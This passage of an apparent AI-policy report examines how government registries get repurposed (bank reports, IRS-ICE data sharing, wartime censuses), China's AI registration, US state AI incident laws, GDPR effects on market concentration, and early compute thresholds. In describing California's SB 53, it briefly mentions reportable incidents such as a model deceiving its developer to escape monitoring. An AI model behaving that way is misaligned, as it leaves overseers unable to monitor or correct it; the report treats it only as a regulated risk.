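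About 96 percent of the 2025 searches came from a few federal agencies that have connected the data to their own systems. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that nine agencies had agreements to download the data. They can then combine it with other databases. The agencies must keep access logs, but FinCEN does not track what they do with the data internally.

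GAO found that law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4 percent of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. That figure excludes suspicious-activity reports, which investigators probably use more because a bank files one only after noticing something odd. The FBI linked 38.8 percent of its active complex financial crime investigations to either type of report, and IRS criminal investigators searched the report data in 94 percent of their cases.

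Anthony (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* that this does not justify the system. He estimates that reports started only about 275 tax-agency investigations in 2025, and he reasons that if investigators mostly consult the data after they already suspect someone, they could get a warrant instead. His figure is slightly too low because it appears to count only cases that began with a suspicious-activity report. Including cases that began with other reports would give about 308. He also compares one agency's cases with all reports from all businesses. But the distinction between starting an investigation and assisting one is important, and FinCEN does not publish how many FBI investigations began with reports.

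Another practical difficulty with Anthony's proposal is that an investigator who doesn't know where a suspect banks doesn't know where to serve a warrant. The United States partly solves this through section 314(a) of the Patriot Act, under which FinCEN sends banks the names of people or companies whom investigators reasonably suspect of terrorism or money laundering, and the banks search their own accounts. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN sent 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses. A regulator could query cloud companies in the same way without holding a national list of their customers.

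The system has also grown without anyone misusing it. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never raised it. GAO calculates that, adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and that a threshold adjusted this way would have removed at least 90 percent of cash reports every year since 2014. Legislators and regulators also extended the reporting duty to more kinds of business, and after the attacks of September 2001 Congress added counterterrorism intelligence to the law's purposes. The reach of a fixed compute threshold could grow even faster as compute gets cheaper.

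In the largest known breach, Natalie Edwards, a senior adviser at FinCEN, passed confidential reports to a journalist at BuzzFeed News. In September 2020 BuzzFeed and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the FinCEN Files, based on more than 2,100 suspicious-activity reports that described over $2 trillion in transactions. A judge sentenced Edwards to six months in prison in 2021. Many people thought the stories served the public, because they showed that large banks kept moving money the banks themselves considered suspicious. But the reports record suspicions that nobody has tested in court, and the people named in them had no chance to respond before the leak. A leaked AI incident report could be just as one-sided, for example if a developer filed it within days of the incident and later found a harmless explanation.

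### Tax records and immigration enforcement

The Watergate investigations of the 1970s exposed abuses of tax records, and in 1976 Congress made the records confidential. Section 6103 of the tax code lists the exceptions. One allows the Internal Revenue Service to give certain information to federal officers who are "personally and directly engaged" in a criminal investigation unrelated to tax. The officer must make a written request that includes the taxpayer's name and address, and may use the information only for that investigation.

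In 2025 the IRS signed an agreement to share information with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which then asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), the IRS disclosed an address where the name and social security number in ICE's file matched its own records, without comparing the address ICE had supplied with the one it held. ICE's address field needed to contain only a five- or nine-digit number in place of a postcode, and the number didn't have to be a real postcode, as The Straits Times' *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* reports.

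The IRS disclosed 47,289 addresses, and the government's lawyers said all of them went to a single ICE employee. The IRS later admitted that some of the addresses ICE had supplied were plainly deficient, such as "Unknown Address," and estimated that these made up less than 5 percent of the disclosures. The requirement that agencies supply an address is meant to stop them from using tax records as a directory to find people, and the automated matching largely defeated it.

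In February 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington declined to block the agreement itself, finding that section 6103 probably permits the IRS to give out an address on a proper request, even if the requesting agency wants nothing else. But in September 2026 the same court upheld an order blocking the procedure the IRS had used. It considered the procedure probably unlawful because ICE did not have to supply an address and because the recipients weren't limited to officers working on each case. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* quotes the judges calling the automated review a "far cry" from how such sharing should work. The government had argued that an officer could be personally engaged in an investigation that starts with a broad look at agency data, and that the order would hamper law enforcement.

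A Massachusetts court went further in February 2026 and barred ICE from looking at or using the addresses it already had. The government appealed. At a hearing in October, the judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the exception could expose nearly anyone's tax returns, according to *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* (Manganis, 2026).

Courts can therefore enforce purpose limits and still act too late to protect the first people affected. The first order against the IRS came in November 2025, months after the agency had sent the addresses. The limits did stop further disclosures, which a vaguer law might not have done. Section 6103 specifies who may receive information, for what purposes, and what a valid request must contain, so judges had definite terms to enforce. A chip registry law that allowed sharing "for law enforcement purposes" would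 give judges much less to enforce.

### Wartime population registers

The US government promised to keep answers to the 1940 census confidential. Soon after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the Census Bureau produced counts of Japanese Americans for small areas, in some places down to city blocks. The Army used these counts to plan the removal of about 120,000 people from the West Coast. The counts contained no names, so they did not break the promise, but they were enough to harm a whole group.

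In March 1942, Congress removed the legal protection for census information through the Second War Powers Act, which allowed the Commerce Department to give it to other agencies for use in the war. The statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson reported in 2007 that the Census Bureau had given the Secret Service the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area in 1943, which was lawful at the time. The wartime exception lapsed in 1947, and the Justice Department said in 2010 that the Patriot Act did not override the census law that Congress passed after the lapse.

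In the Netherlands, municipal registers recorded each resident's religion for administrative purposes. Germany invaded in 1940 and took control of the Dutch administration, and in January 1941 the occupiers ordered Jews to register. Nearly everyone complied, and officials could check the results against the existing registers. About three quarters of the roughly 140,000 Jews in the country died, compared with about a quarter in France. Historians attribute the difference partly to the thorough registers, but also to the type of German administration, the cooperation of Dutch officials and the lack of places to hide. Survival rates varied widely between Dutch provinces, although all kept similar registers.

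An AI chip registry would hold nothing as dangerous to individuals as a list of people by religion, but the Dutch case is still relevant to registry design. The officials who created the original records could not have known who would control them in 1941, so they could have avoided the problem only by recording less. Designers of chip registries can also limit what they record, since tracing a smuggled chip requires its serial number and owner but not the names of everyone who has used it.

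### China's registration of algorithms and AI services

China runs the largest registration system for AI itself. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can shape public opinion or mobilise people must file details with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. A filing includes the type of algorithm, its uses and the company's own safety assessment. The regulator published its first list in August 2022, with 30 algorithms from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. In August 2023 the authorities extended the duty to generative AI services for the public, and by the end of 2024 they had registered 302 such services.

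Generative AI services must also pass a content assessment. The rules require them to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of the state. A technical standard from February 2024 sets out how developers should check this:

- They write a bank of at least 2,000 questions on risks that include political content, test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and need acceptable answers to 90 percent.
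- They test it on questions that it should refuse to answer, and it must refuse at least 95 percent.
- They test it on ordinary questions about subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, and it may refuse no more than 5 percent.

The third test prevents a developer from passing by building a model that refuses to discuss politics at all.

The political purpose was in the rules from the beginning, so this isn't function creep. Limiting a system to its stated purpose doesn't help when that purpose is the problem. But a safety regulator in any country might want many of the same procedures, including a question bank, a pass mark and a filing before release. A government that already ran such a system for dangerous chemistry could add political questions without building anything new.

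The Chinese system is good evidence that a state can make AI services pass a content test before release, but weak evidence that a registry would lead to censorship in a democracy where courts can review the test questions. China controlled its media and internet long before it registered algorithms, and companies there cannot rely on independent courts to strike down a political test. A law could reduce the risk of censorship by limiting mandatory tests to a short list of physical dangers and requiring the regulator to publish the categories.

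### American rules on cloud customers and safety incidents

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for cloud companies. It would have required American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and collect their names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses. Providers would have had to keep these records for two years after an account closed, and to report foreign customers who used their services to train large AI models capable of assisting cyberattacks.

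The proposal's purpose widened before any company had filed a report. The identity checks came from President Trump's January 2021 order, which aimed to catch foreign hackers renting American servers. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added the training reports. Cloud companies objected that the checks would push foreign customers towards providers elsewhere. The department had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports but left the 2021 order in force. Ansari describes the 2023 order as a working precedent for customer checks. It is a precedent for writing such a rule, but the rule never took effect, so nobody can tell how well the government would have protected the information.

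California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires far less information. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include injuries caused by losing control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework and send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

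Under the law, developers may remove trade secrets from documents they publish, but must describe the type of information removed and keep the full version for five years. The incident reports go only to officials and are exempt from California's public records law, but officials may share them with the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. This sharing rule is much looser than section 6103. A federal agency in a dispute with a developer might obtain a report the developer wrote for a state emergency office.

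Under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, the largest developers must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and they too may redact trade secrets from what they publish. Neither state requires a list of chips or cloud customers, so the police would learn little about private individuals from either law. An incident report could still be very useful to a hacker or a rival, particularly before the developer has fixed the problem. Shorter deadlines increase this risk because developers have less time to fix a problem before reporting it.

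### Which limits held

Supporters of AI registries usually reply that good limits would prevent these abuses. The cases allow a rough check of the most common proposals.

The regular reviews that Sastry and colleagues propose would keep coverage narrow only if officials acted on them. The Treasury could have raised its cash threshold by regulation at any time in fifty years but never did, even as unread reports piled up. The agency that receives reports has little reason to reduce their number, and others bear the cost of filing. An AI law could reverse this default, for instance by ending the duty to report unless the regulator set a new threshold every two years.

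Purpose limits worked partly in the tax case and failed in the census case, mainly because Congress had left section 6103 in place but suspended the confidentiality of the census in 1942. A purpose limit can restrain an agency that ignores the law, but a legislature can remove the limit. Enforcing one also requires someone who is able to sue. The tax cases went ahead because taxpayers' organisations had legal standing, but a company may never learn that officials have searched its entry in a chip registry. The law could require the regulator to notify a registered company, after a delay, of each search of its entry.

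Separate custody reduces the damage from a leak. Edwards could copy thousands of reports because they were all in one database. If records stay with cloud companies or banks, a thief has to break into many systems, and an official has to send a request that leaves a trace. Separate custody did not protect the Dutch registers, though each municipality kept its own, because the occupiers could give orders to every municipality. Agencies can also undo the separation by downloading copies, as nine have done with bank reports.

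Deletion protects even against a hostile successor government, which cannot search records that no longer exist. None of the records in the bank, tax or census cases had an early deletion date. In March 1943 members of the Dutch resistance set fire to the Amsterdam population register, but they destroyed only about 15 percent of the cards, and deportations had already been under way for eight months. American gun law is a better precedent. It requires the FBI to destroy identifying records of approved buyers within 24 hours of a background check. A chip registry would have to keep its records longer to trace smuggled chips, but perhaps no longer than the three to five years the chips are likely to remain in use. A regulator that wanted to study long-term trends could keep yearly totals, though totals for very small areas can be dangerous too, as the counts of Japanese Americans showed.

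Penalties seem to work better against individuals than against official policy. Edwards went to prison, and in 2024 a judge sentenced Charles Littlejohn, an IRS contractor, to five years for leaking the tax returns of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people. The threat of prison didn't prevent either leak, although it may have deterred others. It also didn't stop the IRS from approving the 2025 disclosures, even though the same statute covers them. The appeals court warned officials of possible civil and criminal consequences, but the Justice Department, which would have to prosecute, had defended the policy in court.

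Governments can also limit how many agencies have access to a registry. In 2024 the US Treasury began to collect the identities of company owners. GAO reports that the Treasury gave six law enforcement agencies access, compared with 464 agencies that had access to bank reports, and was still developing further policies against unauthorised use. The registry is too new to show whether access will stay that limited. In 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting, so a registry can also shrink after a change of government.

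### What case histories cannot count

These cases show that records do get repurposed, and in several ways: a legislature adds a purpose, an agency reads an exception broadly, an invader seizes the files, or an employee leaks them. Each calls for a different protection. Like the wiretapping cases, these cannot show how often misuse happens, because registers that officials use properly attract little notice.

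Even a detailed record of use may not show the rate of misuse. FinCEN publishes the number of searches each year but not how many an auditor found improper. If one search in 10,000 were improper (an invented figure), there would have been about 6,400 improper searches in fiscal 2025, and the published totals would be the same. To estimate the rate, an independent auditor would have to draw a random sample of searches and ask the officials to justify each one. That would be easy to require of a new chip registry if the law made every agency keep its searches in one log.

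AI registries differ from these cases in ways that affect how likely misuse is. Most entries in a chip registry would concern companies with lawyers, which can resist improper requests better than an immigrant taxpayer can. But an official could easily single out one developer in a registry of perhaps a few dozen large ones, whereas ICE needed computer matching to find people among more than a million names.

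## Evidence on whether regulation favours large firms

Economists can test the fixed-cost argument more easily than they can measure the risk of misuse, because firms leave records of what they buy, how much they raise and which products they withdraw. The best-measured example is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. It requires firms to limit the personal data they process and allows fines of up to 4 percent of a firm's worldwide revenue. Like a broad AI law, it applied to many kinds of firm at once, and few knew at first how strictly regulators would enforce it.

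### Website suppliers

Websites rely on outside companies to sell advertising, count visitors and host videos. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tested whether the GDPR changed which of these companies websites used. The researchers loaded the home pages of 27,303 popular sites up to 14 times between May and December 2018, through a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which outside companies each page contacted.

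A week after the law took effect, the average site used 12.4 suppliers, down from 14.5. Sites mostly kept the largest suppliers. Sites that had used both Google's advertising system and a rival's, then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9 percent of the time.

Johnson and colleagues measured concentration by adding up the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. Four firms with 25 percent each score 2,500. If one grows to 40 percent and the others shrink to 20, the score rises to 2,800. Among advertising suppliers, the score rose from 348 to 436, or 25 percent. Across all suppliers it rose 17 percent. Google and Facebook account for that whole increase, since the score fell 6 percent without them.

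Most of this was temporary. By the end of 2018, the number of suppliers per site and overall concentration had returned to about their earlier levels, although advertising was still 6.3 percent more concentrated than before.

The sudden drop is more reliable evidence than the recovery, because about three quarters of the drop happened within days of the deadline, when little else is likely to have changed. But the researchers had only one set of observations from before the law took effect, and no comparison group of websites unaffected by it. Such a group is hard to find, since American sites must follow the GDPR if they target Europeans, and some sites change their practices for everyone. The use of outside suppliers had grown about 6 percent in the previous year, so continued growth may explain the recovery and hide a lasting effect of the law. *The Impact of the General Data Protection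 Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) uses publishers outside the EU for comparison, which accounts for general growth but will understate the law's effect if those publishers changed their behaviour too.

Weak enforcement may also explain the recovery, since regulators did not impose major fines on this industry until December 2020. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) followed 6,387 websites for longer and found that weekly visits were down 4.9 percent after three months and 10 percent after eighteen. The decline grew with enforcement. The smallest sites lost the most, although nearly a quarter of sites gained visits.

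Websites' decisions, rather than users' refusals, seem to have caused the concentration among suppliers. Concentration rose 20 percent on sites that had tools for cookie notices or consent requests and 17 percent on sites that didn't. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may prefer large suppliers because they offer a better product or seem legally safer. A hospital could choose a large AI supplier for the same reasons, even if the law placed no duties on smaller ones.

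### Start-up funding

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared investment in EU and American technology firms before and after GDPR took effect. According to MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*, the study found 17.6 percent fewer deals in the EU relative to the United States, and 39.6 percent less money per deal. Firms up to three years old had 19 percent fewer deals, a drop only slightly larger than the average.

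These estimates changed as the research continued. A later press release on PR Newswire, which quotes Wagman, reported 26.1 percent fewer deals a month and 33.8 percent less money per deal over the first year. The journal article, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, adds firms from the rest of the world to the comparison and reports that newer, data-related and consumer ventures suffered most. All versions report that EU investment fell in relative terms.

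The early figures also appear inconsistent. If the number of deals fell by 17.6 percent and the money in each by 39.6 percent, total investment should have halved. But MediaPost also quotes a fall of $3.38 million from an average of $23.18 million a week for each country and type of technology, which is only about 15 percent. One possible explanation is that small deals shrank a lot and large ones hardly at all. That would fit the claim that regulation favours large firms, but the summary figures aren't enough to confirm it.

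Investors who moved their money across the Atlantic could also have exaggerated the EU's estimated loss. Suppose EU and American firms each receive 100, and investors then move 10 from the EU to the United States. The EU has lost 10, but the gap between the two is now 20. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that American investors pulled back from EU ventures and moved towards ventures closer to home, though they partly made up for this by investing alongside European lead investors. The loss of investment in EU start-ups may therefore be smaller than the headline figures, but it still matters for entrenchment because start-ups often become the challengers to large firms.

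### Phone apps

The largest and most disputed measured effects come from phone apps. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2 percent in the following quarters.

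Janßen and colleagues looked for a comparison group of apps that the law did not affect, but found none. In the following year, 42.1 percent of apps by EU developers left the store. For developers in India, Japan, Russia and three other non-EU countries, the figure ranged from 37.7 to 50 percent. They interpret these similar rates as a sign of the law's worldwide reach, but one would also expect similar rates if the cause had nothing to do with the law.

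*The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022) suggests that apps may have left Google's store because of a purge of low-quality apps that Google began in December 2017. The total number of apps in Apple's store did not fall similarly. Janßen and colleagues had already argued that Google's privacy enforcement came too early or too late to explain the exits. They also pointed out that 29.7 percent of apps that requested sensitive permissions left within one quarter, compared with 15.6 percent of those that didn't. But Google's purge might also have removed intrusive apps at a higher rate. Settling this would require Google's records of which apps it removed.

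The exits would matter little for competition even if the GDPR caused all of them, because the apps that left had only about 3.3 percent of total usage. The fall in new apps matters more. Google's purge explains that fall less well than it explains the exits, because the number of new apps in Apple's store also roughly halved. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, so the law may have prevented successful apps as well as unpopular ones. If so, popular apps already in the stores faced fewer challengers.

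Even this evidence has weaknesses. The number of new apps was already falling before the law took effect, which could mean that developers anticipated it or that the market was maturing. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app because of the GDPR, but that doesn't show how much of the worldwide fall was due to the law. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the law will eventually reduce the benefit users get from apps by about a third. This estimate depends on the GDPR having caused the whole fall in new apps, and it comes from a working paper that had not been peer reviewed.

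### Do the smallest firms pay the most?

Critics of regulation often assume that its burden shrinks steadily as firms grow. A much-quoted 2010 study by Nicole and Mark Crain for the US Small Business Administration put the annual cost of federal rules at $10,585 per employee in firms with fewer than 20 workers and $7,755 in firms with 500 or more. Other researchers criticised its methods, particularly its use of an international opinion-based index to estimate the cost of economic regulation.

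*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2023), by Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic, estimates that American workplaces spent an average of 1.34 percent of their wage bill on complying with rules between 2002 and 2014. The share rose with size, peaked at workplaces with about 500 employees, and then fell. The estimates are based on data on the jobs that workplaces filled and descriptions of the tasks in each job.

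This pattern makes sense if regulators exempt the smallest firms or rarely inspect them, while the largest firms spread the cost of compliance over more workers. A medium-sized firm gets neither advantage. AI rules might therefore most hurt serious challengers that have just become large enough to regulate, rather than start-ups with ten employees.

But the study counts only a firm's own staff, so a small firm that pays an outside lawyer instead of hiring a compliance officer would appear to spend nothing on compliance. It also leaves out firms that never opened because the rules deterred their founders, and the app study suggests these could be the larger part of the effect. The staffing study therefore weakens the claim that the smallest firms always suffer most, but it does not show that regulation is harmless to them.

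### What AI rules have cost so far

Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement of how the EU AI Act or any US state AI law has affected start-ups or investment. There has been little to measure, because the EU has postponed most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, and California's SB 53 is new and covers only a handful of developers. The available estimates are forecasts, mostly from before the EU passed its law.

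The European Commission estimated in 2021 that complying with its proposed AI Act would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. In the supporting study, researchers led by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, estimated that setting up a quality management system from nothing would cost €193,000 to €330,000. Many makers of medical devices already have such a system because other laws require it. A newcomer without one might pay dozens of times as much as an established firm of the same size for the same permission to sell.

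The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy technology regulation, estimated in the same year that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent. CEPS researchers objected that the estimate assumed every firm would face the costs of a firm with no existing safeguards. In 2022 the German organisation appliedAI surveyed 113 European AI start-ups. At least a third expected the law to treat their products as high-risk, compared with the 5 to 15 percent the Commission had assumed. Start-ups that dislike a proposed law have a reason to exaggerate its reach, and the Commission had a reason to understate it.

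These forecasts have little bearing on the largest models. The supplier studies are probably a better guide to the firms that build products on those models, since a small company selling a recruitment tool is more like an advertising supplier than like OpenAI.

### What experts say about industry influence

A firm might also gain from regulation because it helped write the rules. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), asking which outcomes would count as regulatory capture in American AI policy and how companies might bring them about.

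The 17 experts worried mainly about no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that served some goals at the expense of others. Few of their concerns fit the classic case of a company seeking rules to keep out competitors. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy and ten mentioned influence over academic research.

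The study helps identify channels of influence that lobbying records miss, such as a company's funding of the researchers whom officials consult. But 17 interviews can't show how often influence succeeds, and people who study AI policy may notice the kind of capture they already expect. The interviewees' view does fit the evidence on banks, whose lobbying has mostly aimed at looser rules.

### What a company's support proves

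AI companies have supported some controls and opposed others. *Certified Safe* cites written answers that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave the US Senate in 2023 as support for requiring a regulator's approval before firms sell the most capable models. On 24 May, eight days after he testified to the Senate, Altman warned that OpenAI might leave the EU because of its planned rules, as Zhang (2024) recounts in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*. He withdrew the threat within days.

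Self-interest could explain both positions, but Altman may also have thought that the EU's draft dealt with the wrong problems. Approval rules also had supporters outside AI companies, such as Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, whom *Certified Safe* cites.

The later record is just as mixed. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models. Anthropic asked for changes, including limiting the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of them, the company said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure, while technology trade groups lobbied against it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic supported two more California bills. Under SB 813, private organisations supervised by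 the state would assess AI developers, much as Ball proposes. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors.

A company's support for a law is weak evidence that the law would entrench that company. As an invented example, if 30 percent of proposed AI laws would entrench the leading developers, those developers might support 80 percent of those laws and 50 percent of the others. They might support the others because they already follow the rules or want to avoid stricter ones. With these numbers, their support for a law raises the chance that it would entrench them from 30 to about 41 percent, which is a reason to read the bill more carefully but not to reject it.

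Large firms' opposition to a rule can also be a misleading sign of whether it favours them. Large American technology companies lobbied hard against the GDPR, yet Google and Facebook ended up with a larger share of a smaller market. Suppose a leading supplier has 15 of 100 contracts and, after a new rule, the total falls to 76 and the leader keeps 14. The leader had good reason to oppose the rule because it lost business, but its market share rose from 15 to 18 percent.

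The amendments that companies ask for are better evidence. A developer that wanted to keep out competitors would ask legislators to lower a threshold or add a licensing requirement. Anthropic's requests on SB 1047 would instead mostly have made the law easier for everyone it covered. This fits the experts' fear of weak regulation better than the fear of a closed market. But companies make many requests in private, so the public record may leave out the most revealing ones.

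Nvidia, the chip company with the most market power, has campaigned against compulsory tracking and kill switches, although the fixed-cost argument implies that it would gain from a mandate for on-chip mechanisms. It probably expects to lose more from foreign customers who distrust its chips than it would gain from weaker competition at home. Its opposition is evidence against the claim that chip controls benefit Nvidia, though it doesn't show that a smaller American chip designer would do any better under them.

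The interests of chip sellers and buyers diverged more clearly over the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 proposal in the US Congress that would have required chip makers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia opposed it, but the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest buyers, supported it. Their support is consistent with concern about Chinese AI, but the proposal would also have given both companies priority over foreign competitors. Legislators left it out of that year's defence package.

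### Revenue thresholds

Supporters of AI regulation usually answer the entrenchment objection by exempting small developers. Illinois's SB 315 applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, the threshold California uses for its heaviest duties. The GDPR did much less for small firms. It excuses those with fewer than 250 employees from some record-keeping, but not if they process personal data more than occasionally, as most online businesses do. The GDPR studies therefore probably overstate the direct harm that an AI law with a high revenue threshold would do to small developers.

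A threshold can also discourage firms from growing. Some French labour rules begin to apply at 50 employees, and in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found unusually many firms just below that size. AI developers are less likely to behave this way, because a company with $450 million in revenue that expects to reach $2 billion would have little reason to stop growing to avoid an audit. But it might move some of its sales to a sister company. California prevents this by counting affiliated companies' revenue too.

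Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised billions of dollars without selling a product, so a revenue threshold would exempt it however capable its models became. A law that uses only revenue protects new competitors but misses some well-funded ones.

An exemption also doesn't stop customers from preferring regulated suppliers. If certification under a scheme like SB 813 became a normal condition of hospital contracts, a small developer would have to pay for it anyway or lose the business. The website studies suggest this could happen quickly, since sites changed suppliers within days, before any regulator had fined them. Legislators could limit the effect by subsidising certification for small firms or barring public bodies from requiring it where the law does not.

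A law that exempts small firms may still affect those that build products on other companies' models. Many start-up founders opposed SB 1047, although it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and some expensive modifications of them. One of their fears was that companies such as Meta would stop releasing models that anyone could download and adapt. The bill never became law, so this was never tested.

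### Entrenchment in the audit and chip markets

Rules create customers for companies that help others comply. Use of privacy-compliance suppliers more than doubled in the first six months of the GDPR, according to Johnson and colleagues. Over the same period, the two largest suppliers' combined market share rose from 83 to 92 percent, and the market's concentration score rose by 56.5 percent.

*Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) tracked suppliers of cookie-consent tools over several years. Before the GDPR, more than 40 percent of websites with such a tool used Iubenda, which was popular mainly in Italy. Newer companies such as Cookiebot and OneTrust soon cut into its lead, and more companies now compete than at the start. But fewer than ten suppliers entered the market each year from 2021 to 2023. The early years of a new compliance market may therefore be the best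 time for legislators to keep it open.

AI auditing could become more concentrated than cookie-consent tools, because it would have far fewer customers. Suppose a law covers ten developers that each buy one audit a year for $5 million, and an audit firm needs $20 million a year to pay its specialists and keep its facilities secure (all invented figures). Each audit firm would need four clients, so the market could support only two firms. Raising the law's revenue threshold to exempt more small developers would shrink the market further. Financial auditing is highly concentrated even with many more customers. In 2008 the US Government Accountability Office reported that four firms audited 98 percent of American public companies with revenue above $1 billion.

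A register of auditors, as in AB 1405, could help new auditors by making them easier to find, or hurt them if the entry requirements became expensive. Governments could also lower the cost of entry by running secure testing facilities that any approved auditor could use. Developers might support such a facility because auditors would charge them more if there were only two.

Newcomers in chip design would need a separate exemption, but exempting companies that sell fewer than 20,000 chips a year could leave enough chips outside the control for a leading training run. Smugglers would also know which brands to buy. Governments could better help newcomers by paying for an open design of the control mechanism that any company could copy. Each company would still have to build the mechanism into its chips and have inspectors test it, but would not have to invent it.

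## What has happened to the first AI rules

Critics who call AI rules premature expect governments to keep them long after the assumptions behind them have failed. Two of the earliest rules are now old enough to provide a first test of this. The United States and the European Union both imposed legal duties based on the amount of compute used to train a model. The United States revoked its rule after less than fifteen months, while the EU has kept its threshold but postponed other large parts of the same law.

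### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required developers to tell the US government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of its safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data, such as protein sequences.

The higher figure, 10^26, was meant to apply only until the Commerce Department defined which models developers had to report. The order gave the department 90 days to do this. Pistillo and Villalobos noted in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) that the department still had no definition at the end of 2024, eleven months after the deadline.

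On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule on quarterly reports from AI developers the previous September but never finished it. A final rule would have been harder to remove, because US agencies normally have to invite public comment before they repeal one, while a president can revoke an executive order with a signature.

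No publicly known model crossed 10^26 while the order was in force. The first was xAI's Grok-3, released a month after the revocation, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Officials may still have received some reports, because the duty also covered companies that were planning such models. The biological limit, by contrast, applied to models that did not seem unusually dangerous. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) pointed out that one protein model had already exceeded it sixfold without seeming any more dangerous than its predecessors. Developers could also avoid that limit by keeping biological data below half of the training material.

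The order is no longer in force, but later rules have used its 10^26 threshold. California's legislature used it in SB 1047 and SB 53, and so did the short-lived AI Diffusion Rule on chip exports. A shared threshold lets a developer count its computation only once. But legislators copied a figure that officials were supposed to replace within three months, and Hooker found that no government had explained why it chose 10^26 or 10^25 over a higher or lower number.

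### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, more than three years after the European Commission proposed it. Its duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk took effect a year later. Developers such as Google, OpenAI and Mistral then had another year to comply, as The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reported. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

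The Act's 10^25-operation threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which a developer can try to rebut. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that this power would cover ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10^24 operations.

The Commission can change the threshold itself through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. The Act grants this power for five years and renews it automatically unless Parliament or the governments object. In October 2025 the Commission published six outside studies on classifying models (European Commission, 2025). One examined the compute threshold, and others considered capabilities and the number of people a model reaches. *Beyond Training*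 (September 2026) still lists 10^25 as the threshold in force.

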